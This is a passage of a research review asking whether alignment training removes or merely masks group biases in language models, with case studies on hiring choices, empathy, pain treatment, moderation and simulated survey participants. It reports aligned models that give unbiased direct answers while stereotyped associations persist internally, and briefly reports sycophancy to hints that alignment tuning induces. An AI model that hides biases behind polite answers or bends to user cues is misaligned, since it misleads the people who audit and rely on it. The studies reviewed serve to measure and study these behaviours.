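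Direct answers and indirect test results are both outputs of the same system, so an indirect result is no better a guide to what a model "really" thinks. A user who asks whether Turks feel nostalgia will get the polite answer, while a user who asks for ten character sketches may get the associations that the word lists revealed. The best way to check would be to examine the sketches.

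## Models before and after alignment training

Comparing a chatbot with its base version is a good way to check whether alignment training has taught it to hide a difference between groups. Meta, for example, has released versions of Llama 3 from before and after this training, and both learned from the same text.

### What removal and masking predict

If training removes a difference between groups, the difference should disappear from direct tests, indirect tests and the model's internal activity. Training that only masks the difference should change just the answers to direct questions.

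Suppose a base model attributes more nostalgia and guilt to Thomas than to Murat, and this gap appears in its ratings, stories and internal activity. If alignment training removed the gap, Murat's feelings would be as complex as Thomas's in all three, whereas if training only masked it, the ratings would be equal but the stories would still give Thomas more regret.

Training might also weaken a difference without removing it, or create one that the base model didn't have. Finding a trace of a stereotype inside an aligned model isn't enough to confirm the prediction about internal activity, because it doesn't prove that the stereotype affects the model's answers.

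The format of the prompt can also distort the comparison, because aligned models normally receive a conversation with markers for each speaker's turn instead of plain text. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B in three conditions: the base model with plain text, the aligned model with the same plain text, and the aligned model with its usual chat format. Comparing the two models on plain text shows the effect of alignment training, and comparing the aligned model's answers in the two formats shows the effect of the format. Aligned models can respond poorly to plain text, however, and an aligned Mistral model gave usable answers only 78% of the time in that format.

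### "Black" and "white" in Llama 3

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, using 9,232 prompts, with direct and indirect versions of each question. The indirect version was a short form of the word-association test. The model received two words, such as "grenade" and "walkman", and had to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. In the direct version, it rated its agreement with a statement that black is more related to one of the words and white to the other. Other prompts contrasted unpleasant words with pleasant ones, or words for guilt with words for innocence.

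The table shows how often the answers linked "black" with the negative word:

| Test | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Neither hypothesis predicts the second row. Removal should have lowered the indirect score to about 50%, and masking should have left it near 64%.

The first row is also hard to interpret, because a base model that agreed or disagreed at random would score about 50%, and this one scored 49.6%. Training may therefore have taught the model to answer the question sensibly, and there may have been little open prejudice to suppress.

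When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's indirect score fell to 38.5%. A score below 50% means the model gave the negative words to the White names more often than to the Black ones. When the prompt included an instruction to consider black and white "purely as colors", the score was 93.6%, almost the same as without it.

The 91.4% may therefore have more to do with colours than with people, as with GPT-4's word lists in the study by Bai and colleagues. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text a chatbot shows to the public, but the results for names are better evidence of how the model judges people, and they go in the opposite direction.

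### Does the aligned model overlook race?

Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so it doesn't apply the caution it has learned about race. It does apply that caution when names make race obvious.

They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" from the word-association prompts into another prompt, which asked whether an unspecified word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much the copied activity raised the probability of each answer. In this table, a positive score means a shift towards "colour" and a negative one a shift towards "race":

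| Source of the copied activity | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" without explanation | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| "Black" and "white" described as colours | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Racial names | −0.04 | −0.35 |

The aligned model's scores fit the explanation well. Sun and colleagues take the base model's near-zero scores to mean that it represents both meanings about equally. But the base model's score hardly changes even for names such as DeShawn, where "colour" makes no sense as an answer. The base model may just be bad at answering the question. If so, the table can't show that training made the model overlook anything.

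In another check, the models described what their internal activity for "black" and "white" represented. The aligned model's descriptions concerned race 74% less often than the base model's on the indirect prompts, and 60% less often on the direct prompts, where the aligned model is supposed to recognize race. Alignment training may therefore have made it less likely to write about race in general.

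The best support for the explanation comes from experiments that changed the supposed cause. When Sun and colleagues replaced the activity for the two words with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white", the aligned 8B model's indirect score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. When they trained the model further on 431 examples that treat the words as racial, the score fell to 42.4%. But many of these examples also describe discrimination, such as the different expectations that Black and White leaders face, so the model may have learned to be careful about prejudice as well as to notice race.

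The small model is also not well suited to testing this theory, which is meant to explain why a model that gives unbiased direct answers fails the indirect test. The small model failed both tests. Even after alignment training, its direct score was 61.1%, compared with 8.1% for the large model.

### Testing a model every 100 steps

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did some of the alignment training themselves. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on pairs of answers in which people had marked the less harmful one, and tested the models again after every 100 steps. Each step was a small update based on 32 examples.

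In the indirect test, the model filled the blanks in a sentence such as "___ is good as ___ is bad" with two names from a mixed list. An answer counted as stereotyped only if both names fitted the stereotype. In the direct test, the model rated its agreement with the same sentence when it named the groups openly. As training continued, the direct score fell to almost zero while the indirect score stayed roughly steady, which is the pattern expected from masking.

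However, a steady score is evidence of a hidden bias only if it is higher than chance. If the list has five White and five Black names, a model that picks two at random will produce the stereotyped combination 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). If it always picks one name from each group but otherwise chooses at random, the figure is 50%. Zhao and colleagues also tested six finished models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their indirect scores for race ranged from 27% to 46%, so none exceeded 50%. The scores for jobs associated with men or women were much higher, from 73% to 100%. Masking could therefore plausibly explain the gender results, but the test provides little evidence of a racial bias to mask.

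The forced-choice objection applies here too, because a model can choose "neutral" and score zero on the direct test but not on the indirect one. This may explain why the gap between the two tests appears even without alignment training. Zhao and colleagues report that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B averages 3% on the direct test and 72% on the indirect test. In their main results, the aligned version averages 21% and 68%. If the figures cover the same six stereotypes, the aligned version agreed with stereotypes more often on the direct test than the base version. A gap between direct and indirect scores in an aligned model therefore doesn't prove that training hid stereotypes.

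Older research on dialect found a similar split. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, with GPT-3, which was not. GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more positively when the prompt named them, but no more positively when the prompt contained only their dialect. The two models may differ in other ways, but *Aligning to What?* (2025) varied the training of Llama 3 and Mistral. Longer training, different sets of preferred answers and examples translated into African American English all made little difference to the bias against the dialect.

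### What stays the same inside the model

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that a model assigned to paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". This test suits base and aligned models equally well because the model doesn't have to answer a question and so can't refuse to.

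Researchers measured the preference for stereotyped sentences in more than 780 saved versions of various models. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, this preference formed within about the first 7% of the initial training and changed little afterwards, including during alignment training. The preference tended to be stronger when the group and the stereotyped word often occurred together in the training text.

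Yahia and colleagues tested whether the aligned models still relied on the same internal information as the base models. They scrambled the word for the group, which weakened the preference for the stereotype, and then restored the missing activity, taking it from either the same model or its base or aligned counterpart. Activity from the base model restored the aligned model's preference about as well as the aligned model's own activity did, and activity from the aligned model worked equally well in the base model.

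This is the strongest evidence that alignment training doesn't fully remove the preference, although it comes from three models with no more than 1.5 billion parameters and covers only gender, race and profession. The size of the preference changed a little. For professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three. The test measures isolated sentences, so it can't show what a model would write in a conversation.

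*Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that instruction training partly reduced gender bias, but the biases of the base and trained models still correlated at more than 0.98. These results are compatible because correlation does not depend on the overall size of the biases. If training halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be perfect. Hu and colleagues found lower bias in instruction-tuned models when they compared sentences about "us" and "them", which would also fit partial removal.

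In a parallel case from politics, Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, had the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete a sentence about a public health insurance proposal that began "Medicare for All would". The base model continued with "be a disaster for the American people", while the aligned model described the proposal neutrally. Across 84 prompts, the range of internal scores on a scale from Democratic to Republican shrank from 1.75 in the base model to 0.40 in the aligned model.

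Tam interprets this as masking, because artificially changing the activity along that scale can still make the aligned model write partisan text. But the internal scores changed along with the answers, which is unexpected if alignment training only masked partisanship. Tam also derived the scale from the aligned model and acknowledges that it may not measure partisanship in the base model.

### Mind attribution with refusals switched off

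None of these experiments asks how much of a mind the model attributes to anyone. The study by Kim and colleagues comes closest. They asked Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all aligned models, how far various things have feelings, intentions, consciousness or free will, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then asked again with the models' trained refusals switched off. The average ratings rose by very different amounts:

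| What the models rated | Increase with refusals off |
|---|---|
| Oceans, trees and other natural things | 2.32 |
| Chatbots | 2.28 |
| Technology, such as robots and cars | 2.13 |
| Animals | 1.62 |
| Humans | 0.74 |

The increase for humans is borderline significant (p = 0.050) and isn't stable. For the larger Gemma model, the increase was 1.28 points when the model reasoned before answering and −0.03 when it answered immediately. Human ratings may also have had less room to rise, since a model that already gives people a 9 for consciousness can add only one point.

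Kim and colleagues treated humans as a single category, so their study can't show whether training affects the minds that models attribute to different human groups. An average increase of 0.74 could come from an increase of 0.74 for every group, or from no increase for one group and 1.48 for another of the same size. Judging by the number of ratings, they asked only three questions about humans, and the published questionnaire doesn't include the wording of those questions.

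Switching off an aligned model's refusals also doesn't turn it back into a base model, because everything else it learned in training remains. To study the effect of training more directly, Kim and colleagues compared the internal activity of Llama 3 8B with that of its base version.

The researchers looked for directions in the models' activity, each defined as the difference between the average activity for two contrasting sets of text. For the "safety" direction, one set contained refusals of harmful requests and the other contained responses that complied with them. For the "mind attribution" direction, one set contained statements that attributed a mind to something, such as that the average robot has consciousness, and the other contained denials of those statements.

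Two directions at 90 degrees are unrelated, and they oppose each other more as the angle rises above 90. In the base model, the angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions was 97 degrees, so they were almost unrelated. In the aligned model, it was 122 degrees, so affirming that a robot is conscious had become more like complying with a harmful request, at least in this respect.

These angles come from the model's last layer, where the change was unusually large. On a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions), going from 97 to 122 degrees is a drop of 0.41, compared with an average drop of 0.17 over all 32 layers.

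The change is probably specific to minds. In a control experiment, Kim and colleagues asked about other properties of the same subjects, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed, and found no significant shift. Developers probably didn't intend the change. The harmful requests that Kim and colleagues used to find the refusals were mostly about crimes and weapons, and hardly any involved attributing a mind to an AI.

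However, all the statements used for the mind attribution direction were about chatbots, technology, animals and nature, so they don't show that the aligned model became less likely to attribute minds to people. Any spillover to humans might appear first for patients whose consciousness is in doubt, such as those in a vegetative state, but the study included no questions about them.

### Differences that training may create

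Alignment training can produce a bias that is almost absent from the base model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested how easily hints in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, change a model's response. In four of the five model families, hints changed the base model's response only 0.2% to 4% as often as the aligned model's. This bias does not involve social groups, and base models may ignore hints partly because they ignore instructions in general. But the result shows that a bias in an aligned model need not come from the original training text.

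Alignment training could create differences between groups if it makes models refuse negative descriptions of some groups more often than of others. Models refuse negative descriptions of racial groups more often than positive ones, but Kumar and colleagues found almost no such gap for social class or accent. A model might therefore refuse to call a member of a racial minority resentful but readily call a working-class person resentful. Kumar and colleagues tested no base models, so they couldn't measure how much of this difference came from training.

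In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) had base and aligned versions of small Gemma and Llama models answer work questions from users who mentioned their race, gender or income. They measured how difficult the answers were to read, and how closely the models' internal activity resembled their activity for sentences by self-described experts. The groups ranked in mostly the same order on this internal measure before and after alignment training. But only the aligned models wrote simpler answers for low-income users.

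That result concerns competence, and giving someone a simpler answer doesn't deny that they have a mind. Some changes in the internal measure also look like overcorrection. In the larger Gemma model, training lowered the expertise score for White users, and Black and Hispanic women ended up with higher scores than other groups. The 38.5% score for racial names in Llama 3 may be overcorrection too, but we would need the base model's score with the same names to tell whether training caused it.

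Caution of this kind could even look like infrahumanization. Take a base model that rates Thomas and Murat equally on four secondary emotions (hope, nostalgia, guilt and contempt) and four primary ones (joy, surprise, fear and anger). Training then makes it wary of insulting immigrants, so it rates Murat one point lower on contempt and anger. It also lowers his guilt by a point, because "guilt" can mean having committed a crime. With Thomas as the comparison, the average differences are:

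Secondary emotions: (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5

Primary emotions: 1 / 4 = 0.25

The infrahumanization index is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, although the model only became more polite. This problem comes from the legal meaning of "guilt", so matching the lists for kindness wouldn't solve it. Replacing "guilt" with "regret" would show whether the model is avoiding the emotion or the accusation.

### The missing comparison

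No published study appears to have measured primary and secondary emotions for different human groups in the same model before and after alignment training. A questionnaire alone would be a poor way to measure this, because base models often don't answer questions properly. In the study by Yahia and colleagues, early versions often failed to give a valid answer even when given five examples.

Their sentence test could be adapted. A model would read "When the letter arrived, Murat felt" and the researcher would record the probability of each emotion word that could come next, then do the same for Thomas. For one secondary and one primary emotion, the score could be:

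log₂ [P(nostalgic | Thomas) / P(nostalgic | Murat)] − log₂ [P(afraid | Thomas) / P(afraid | Murat)]

If "nostalgic" has a probability of 0.4% for Thomas and 0.2% for Murat, and "afraid" has a probability of 2% for both, the score is 1 − 0 = 1, because the secondary emotion is twice as likely for Thomas and the primary emotion is equally likely for both. A real study would average over many names, events and emotion words, with lists matched for kindness and pleasantness.

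The researcher would also collect direct ratings where possible and count the emotions in both models' stories. Suppose the base model scores 1 on the sentence test and favours Thomas in its stories. If the aligned model does the same but rates the two men equally, training has masked the difference. If the difference disappears from the ratings, sentences and stories, it becomes more likely that training removed it, and researchers could look for remaining traces in the model's internal activity. If the base model scores 0 and the aligned model scores 1, training probably caused the difference.

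Comparing a single model before and after alignment training wouldn't be enough to show the training's effect. Yahia and colleagues examined ten small models that differed only in the random choices made during training. Their overall bias scores varied by 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. A gap in how much nostalgia a model attributes to two groups could depend just as much on chance.

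Developers generally don't release the base versions of the most capable chatbots, so outside researchers would have to use open models. OLMo 2 is a good candidate because its developers also publish the training text. Researchers could count how often "nostalgia" and "regret" occur near the names of different groups, and check whether the base model's preferences follow those counts.

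## Effects on decisions, care, moderation and research

If a model attributes less guilt or hope to some groups than to others, this could affect who gets a job, a painkiller or a kind reply. Psychologists have made a similar claim about people. In the hurricane study by Cuddy and colleagues, participants who inferred stronger complex emotions in the victims were more likely to say they would volunteer. But people also prefer to help those they like, so the link may have little to do with how human the victims seemed.

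### Helping and harm among people

*Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions* (Enock and Over, 2022) first reproduced the usual result. 200 right-wing British Christians rated how strongly either Christians or Muslims feel 12 emotions, then how likely they were to donate to a food bank for struggling families from the group they had rated. Each extra point of remorse, grief and guilt attributed to the group went with 0.61 more points of willingness to help, compared with only 0.03 for rage, anger and panic. Since all six emotions are unpleasant and only the first three are secondary, this looks like infrahumanization.

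The researchers then repeated the study with 200 other people and a list that included unkind secondary emotions:

| Emotions attributed to the group | Type | Change in willingness to help, per point |
|---|---|---|
| Admiration, humility, optimism | Kind, secondary | +0.54 |
| Contempt, envy, resentment | Unkind, secondary | −0.55 |
| Contentment, joy, tenderness | Kind, primary | +0.62 |
| Anger, frustration, irritation | Unkind, primary | −0.38 |

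If seeing people as fully human made others help them, the second row would be positive.

In a third study, 130 people read emails in which a colleague or neighbour expressed some of these emotions and asked for a favour. Willingness to help averaged 61.1 out of 100 when the emotions were kind and 33.5 when they were unkind. It averaged 45.7 for secondary emotions and 48.8 for primary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. A fourth study with Christian and Muslim senders showed the same pattern. The email results alone would be weak evidence, because a contemptuous email is unpleasant whatever the reader thinks of the sender's mind, but they agree with the ratings. All four studies measured intentions rather than behaviour. Three of them used right-wing Christians, so the result may not hold for every pair of groups.

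In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023), 208 people read quotes about two invented political parties. The quotes about one party called its members rats, snakes or cockroaches. Participants were more willing to restrict that party's funding or sign a petition to dissolve it. They saw its members as more undesirable, and this explained the extra harm they endorsed. They didn't think the members had fewer uniquely human qualities.

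A model may therefore treat a group worse because of something like dislike, even if it also gives the group low scores for complex emotions.

### Choosing between two people

Bai and colleagues tested whether the associations in their word lists predict choices. A model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each person one of two tasks. In one prompt, it decided which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In another, it decided which of two preschoolers, one Black and one White, should draw something "painful" and which should draw something "joyful". Across eight models and about 26,500 choices, the models disadvantaged the marginalized group more than half the time.

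The researchers tested the link by having GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. Their coefficient of 0.986 means that each one-unit increase in the association score multiplies the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.68, though they report this figure as an increase in the chance of that choice. If GPT-4 made the discriminatory choice half the time at a score of 0, it would make it 73% of the time at a score of 1.

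Putting both tasks in one prompt could produce some of this link, because the model's word list is part of the input for its choice. The tasks also share material, such as "painful" and "joyful", which are both in the word list for "black" and "white". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decision task mirrors the association test, which may make it less realistic. The link would be more convincing if the scores predicted decisions made in a separate conversation about something else, such as a loan.

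When GPT-4 considered one person at a time, it was less biased only for desirable roles, approving 97% of people from marginalized groups and 93% of others. For undesirable roles, it approved 85% and 59%, a gap that an audit of only desirable roles would have missed.

The study measured associations and decisions together, but not mind attribution. A model could assign Ben the management workshop and still rate Julia and Ben as equally capable of remorse, so any link between these decisions and attributing fewer complex emotions to a group is unproven.

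### Empathy towards people seeking support

Researchers can also change who is asking for support and score the empathy of the reply. *Can AI Relate* (2024) compared replies by GPT-4 and two other models, all now old, with replies that people had written to their peers. With almost every model and prompt, Black posters received less empathy than posters whose race was unclear. Human replies to Asian posters showed 12% less empathy than those to White posters, and GPT-4's gap was 17% with one prompt. Part of the human gap may come from differences in what the posters wrote about.

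In *Talk, Listen, Connect* (2024), a team led by Magy Seif El-Nasr of UC Santa Cruz and Mahnaz Roshanaei of Stanford had people and GPT-4o read true stories about good and bad experiences and rate their own empathy from 1 to 5. According to UC Santa Cruz's *AI chatbots perpetuate biases when performing empathy, study finds*, GPT-4o reported more empathy than people did for sad stories but seemed indifferent to happy ones. It also gave higher ratings when the prompt described the person as female.

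Mentioning gender made GPT-4o's ratings slightly less similar to those of the human raters. The correlation fell from 0.250 to 0.232, and the average gap grew from 0.34 to 0.40 standard deviations. A model's rating of its own empathy doesn't necessarily predict how kind its reply will be. GPT-4o's higher empathy ratings for women may come from the stereotype that women are emotional, and they don't show that it attributes simpler feelings to men.

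*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* comes closer to measuring mind attribution and treatment together. The study gave four models 300 events from the ISEAR dataset, each paired with 315 descriptions of the user's age, gender and culture. The models named the user's emotion in one task and wrote a reply in another. A separate program scored how far each reply expressed emotion, interpreted the user's situation and explored feelings the user hadn't mentioned. The models scored lowest on both tasks for users from "Confucian" cultures.

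This could mean that models respond less warmly when they infer weaker feelings, but the researchers didn't report testing this. Scoring answers on eight basic emotions also hides the difference between primary and secondary emotions, since "ashamed" becomes 0.44 disgust and 0.72 sadness. The original one-word answers would be more useful, because a researcher could sort them into primary and secondary emotions and check whether users credited with fewer secondary emotions also received less empathetic replies.

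Some of the effects also depend on what else the prompt says about the user. When the prompt gave only the user's age, Llama 3 70B scored 0.67 points lower (on a scale from 0 to 2) on exploring the feelings of people aged 55 and over. When the prompt also gave gender and culture, the effect of age almost disappeared (−0.003).

Checking only whether a reply offers support reveals even less. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, a study of nursing care plans by GPT-4, found that only about three of 9,600 plans lacked emotional support. Any difference between patients would have to be in the content of that support.

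### Pain ratings and painkillers

Pain is part of experience, the capacity to feel, so a model that underestimated one group's pain would come closer to attributing less mind to its members. Some doctors have underestimated Black patients' pain. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of White medical students and residents, half of whom believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ. The believers gave lower pain ratings to a Black patient.

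Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some of them with several settings, on 56 written cases. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. Versions of the same case differed only in the patient's race and sex, which the prompt stated or implied with a name. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant. In the 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points.

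Six differences were statistically significant under a weaker correction that counted only the tests within one model and setting, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher and offered them opioids 10 percentage points more often. The opioid results were less precise overall, and the smaller of the two studies couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

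Young and Matthews also repeated identical questions, and the models changed their answers nearly as often as when the patient's identity changed. Without this check, random variation could be mistaken for bias. The choice of names also affected the results. Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker's and 0.01 above Todd Walsh's.

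The choice of model made a much larger difference. A White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings.

This study measured both treatment and something close to mind attribution, but it found no consistent gap between groups in pain ratings that could explain worse treatment. The ratings measure how much a particular injury or illness hurts, not how much a person is able to feel. A higher rating also doesn't always lead to more medication. Switching on DeepSeek's reasoning raised its pain ratings by about 0.4 points but made it offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often.

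Other studies disagree about pain treatment. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* describes a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Gemini in which neither model's opioid recommendations differed by race or sex. But in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, the Chinese model Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

*LLM-Guided Pain Management* collected 3.4 million answers from ten models about 1,000 patients, each described in 34 ways. Leyfman reports in *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models* that the models often recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients while labelling the same patients high-risk. This is hard to interpret as denying their pain. The models also estimated each patient's psychological stress, so the data could show whether they recommended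 more medication for patients they rated as more stressed.

Differences in referrals are just as hard to interpret. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other patients. The difference could reflect an assumption that these patients were suffering more, which attributes more experience to them, or that they were less stable and less able to make decisions, which attributes less agency. A count of referrals can't distinguish between these assumptions.

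### Detecting dehumanizing language

Online platforms can use models to find posts that compare people to vermin. The study of invented parties suggests that such posts can do harm even if readers never doubt that the targets are human.

Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech*, tested how well models find them. The updated version from 2025 uses 906 dehumanizing posts, mixed either with 906 random posts or with 906 examples of other hate speech. The main score, F1, combines the share of dehumanizing posts that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. These are the best results for each model:

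| Model | F1 among random posts | F1 among other hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.3% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| Calling every post dehumanizing | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The last row adds a comparison that the researchers don't include, a program that flags every post. Half of the posts are dehumanizing, so it would catch all of those and be right half the time. GPT-4.1 mini did worse than this program, and Qwen and Mistral did only slightly better at telling dehumanization from other hate speech. Claude also needed examples in the prompt. Without them, it scored 67.8% on the harder task.

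The errors varied by target group. Mistral more often missed dehumanizing posts about refugees and South Asians, and Claude more often missed those about lesbians and immigrants. Both models, especially Mistral, wrongly flagged many posts about gay men, Chinese people and trans people as dehumanizing. However, all of these posts were hateful in some other way, so a platform would probably want to remove them anyway.

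Saffari and colleagues' method of calculating misses may also exaggerate the differences between groups. They divide a group's missed posts by all the posts about that group, including those that aren't dehumanizing. Suppose a model misses a third of the dehumanizing posts about each of two groups. If 90 of 100 posts about the first group are dehumanizing, but only 30 of 100 about the second, this method gives miss rates of 30% and 10%.

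The researchers didn't test which emotions the models attribute to refugees or lesbians, and a model may miss an insult simply because the metaphor is unfamiliar. Researchers could test whether mind attribution plays a part by inserting different groups into the same posts and checking whether the model misses more insults against the groups to which it attributes less mind. The dataset's definition mostly describes comparisons with animals and germs, so the test would also need subtler posts, such as one that denies refugees a complex emotion by claiming they don't really miss their homes.

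### Simulated survey participants

Some researchers and companies use models in place of survey participants. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Angelina Wang and colleagues studied how this affects 16 identity groups. They collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States, some answering as themselves and others imitating a group they didn't belong to. They also had four models from 2023, which are now old, answer as members of the same groups.

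The models' answers varied less than people's and often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers. When the models were asked what life is like in America, this was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 23 for White people, so the problem isn't limited to disadvantaged groups. A model playing someone with impaired vision began an answer about immigration with "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances", which a blind person would be unlikely to say when asked about border policy.

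Wang and colleagues say that text that names a group is often written by outsiders, while members seldom state who they are in their own writing. If so, models could also learn outsiders' ideas about what the group feels, including any infrahumanization. But the study didn't measure which emotions the simulated people expressed, or what anyone decided based on their answers. A hospital might drop a service because simulated blind patients didn't want it, but nobody has shown that this happens because a model attributes less mind to blind people.

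Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's word choice made its answers more varied, but they became incoherent before they were as varied as people's.

### How to test the link

A mediation test could show whether mind attribution explains a difference in treatment. Suppose a model offers Murat 12 points less help than Thomas on a 100-point scale. In separate conversations, a researcher asks it to rate both men's emotions and kindness. Murat scores 15 points lower on kindness and, after subtracting any gap in primary emotions, 10 points lower on secondary emotions.

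Using many such cases, the researcher then estimates how much the help changes with one rating when the other stays the same. If a point of secondary emotion is worth 0.1 points of help and a point of kindness is worth 0.6, the gap divides as follows:

Secondary emotions: 10 × 0.1 = 1 point

Kindness: 15 × 0.6 = 9 points

Unexplained: 12 − 1 − 9 = 2 points

In this example, the model attributes fewer complex emotions to Murat and also helps him less, but the difference in emotions accounts for only a twelfth of the difference in help. In a study that left out kindness, that share could easily appear much larger.

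These estimates are still correlations. Some other assumption, for instance that Murat is poor, could affect both the ratings and the help. The researcher should therefore also change the supposed cause, by adding a sentence about what Murat feels and measuring the help again. The four kinds of emotion in Enock and Over's emails would work well here, because the two explanations predict different results:

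| Emotion added to Murat's story | If denied complex emotions reduce help | If dislike reduces help |
|---|---|---|
| Humility (kind, secondary) | More help | More help |
| Tenderness (kind, primary) | No change | More help |
| Resentment (unkind, secondary) | More help | Less help |
| Irritation (unkind, primary) | No change | Less help |

Thomas's story needs the same four additions, since any personal detail might make a model more generous. If Murat fares worse because the model attributes fewer complex emotions to him, mentioning resentment should help Murat more than it helps Thomas, because the model already assumed that Thomas had complex feelings.
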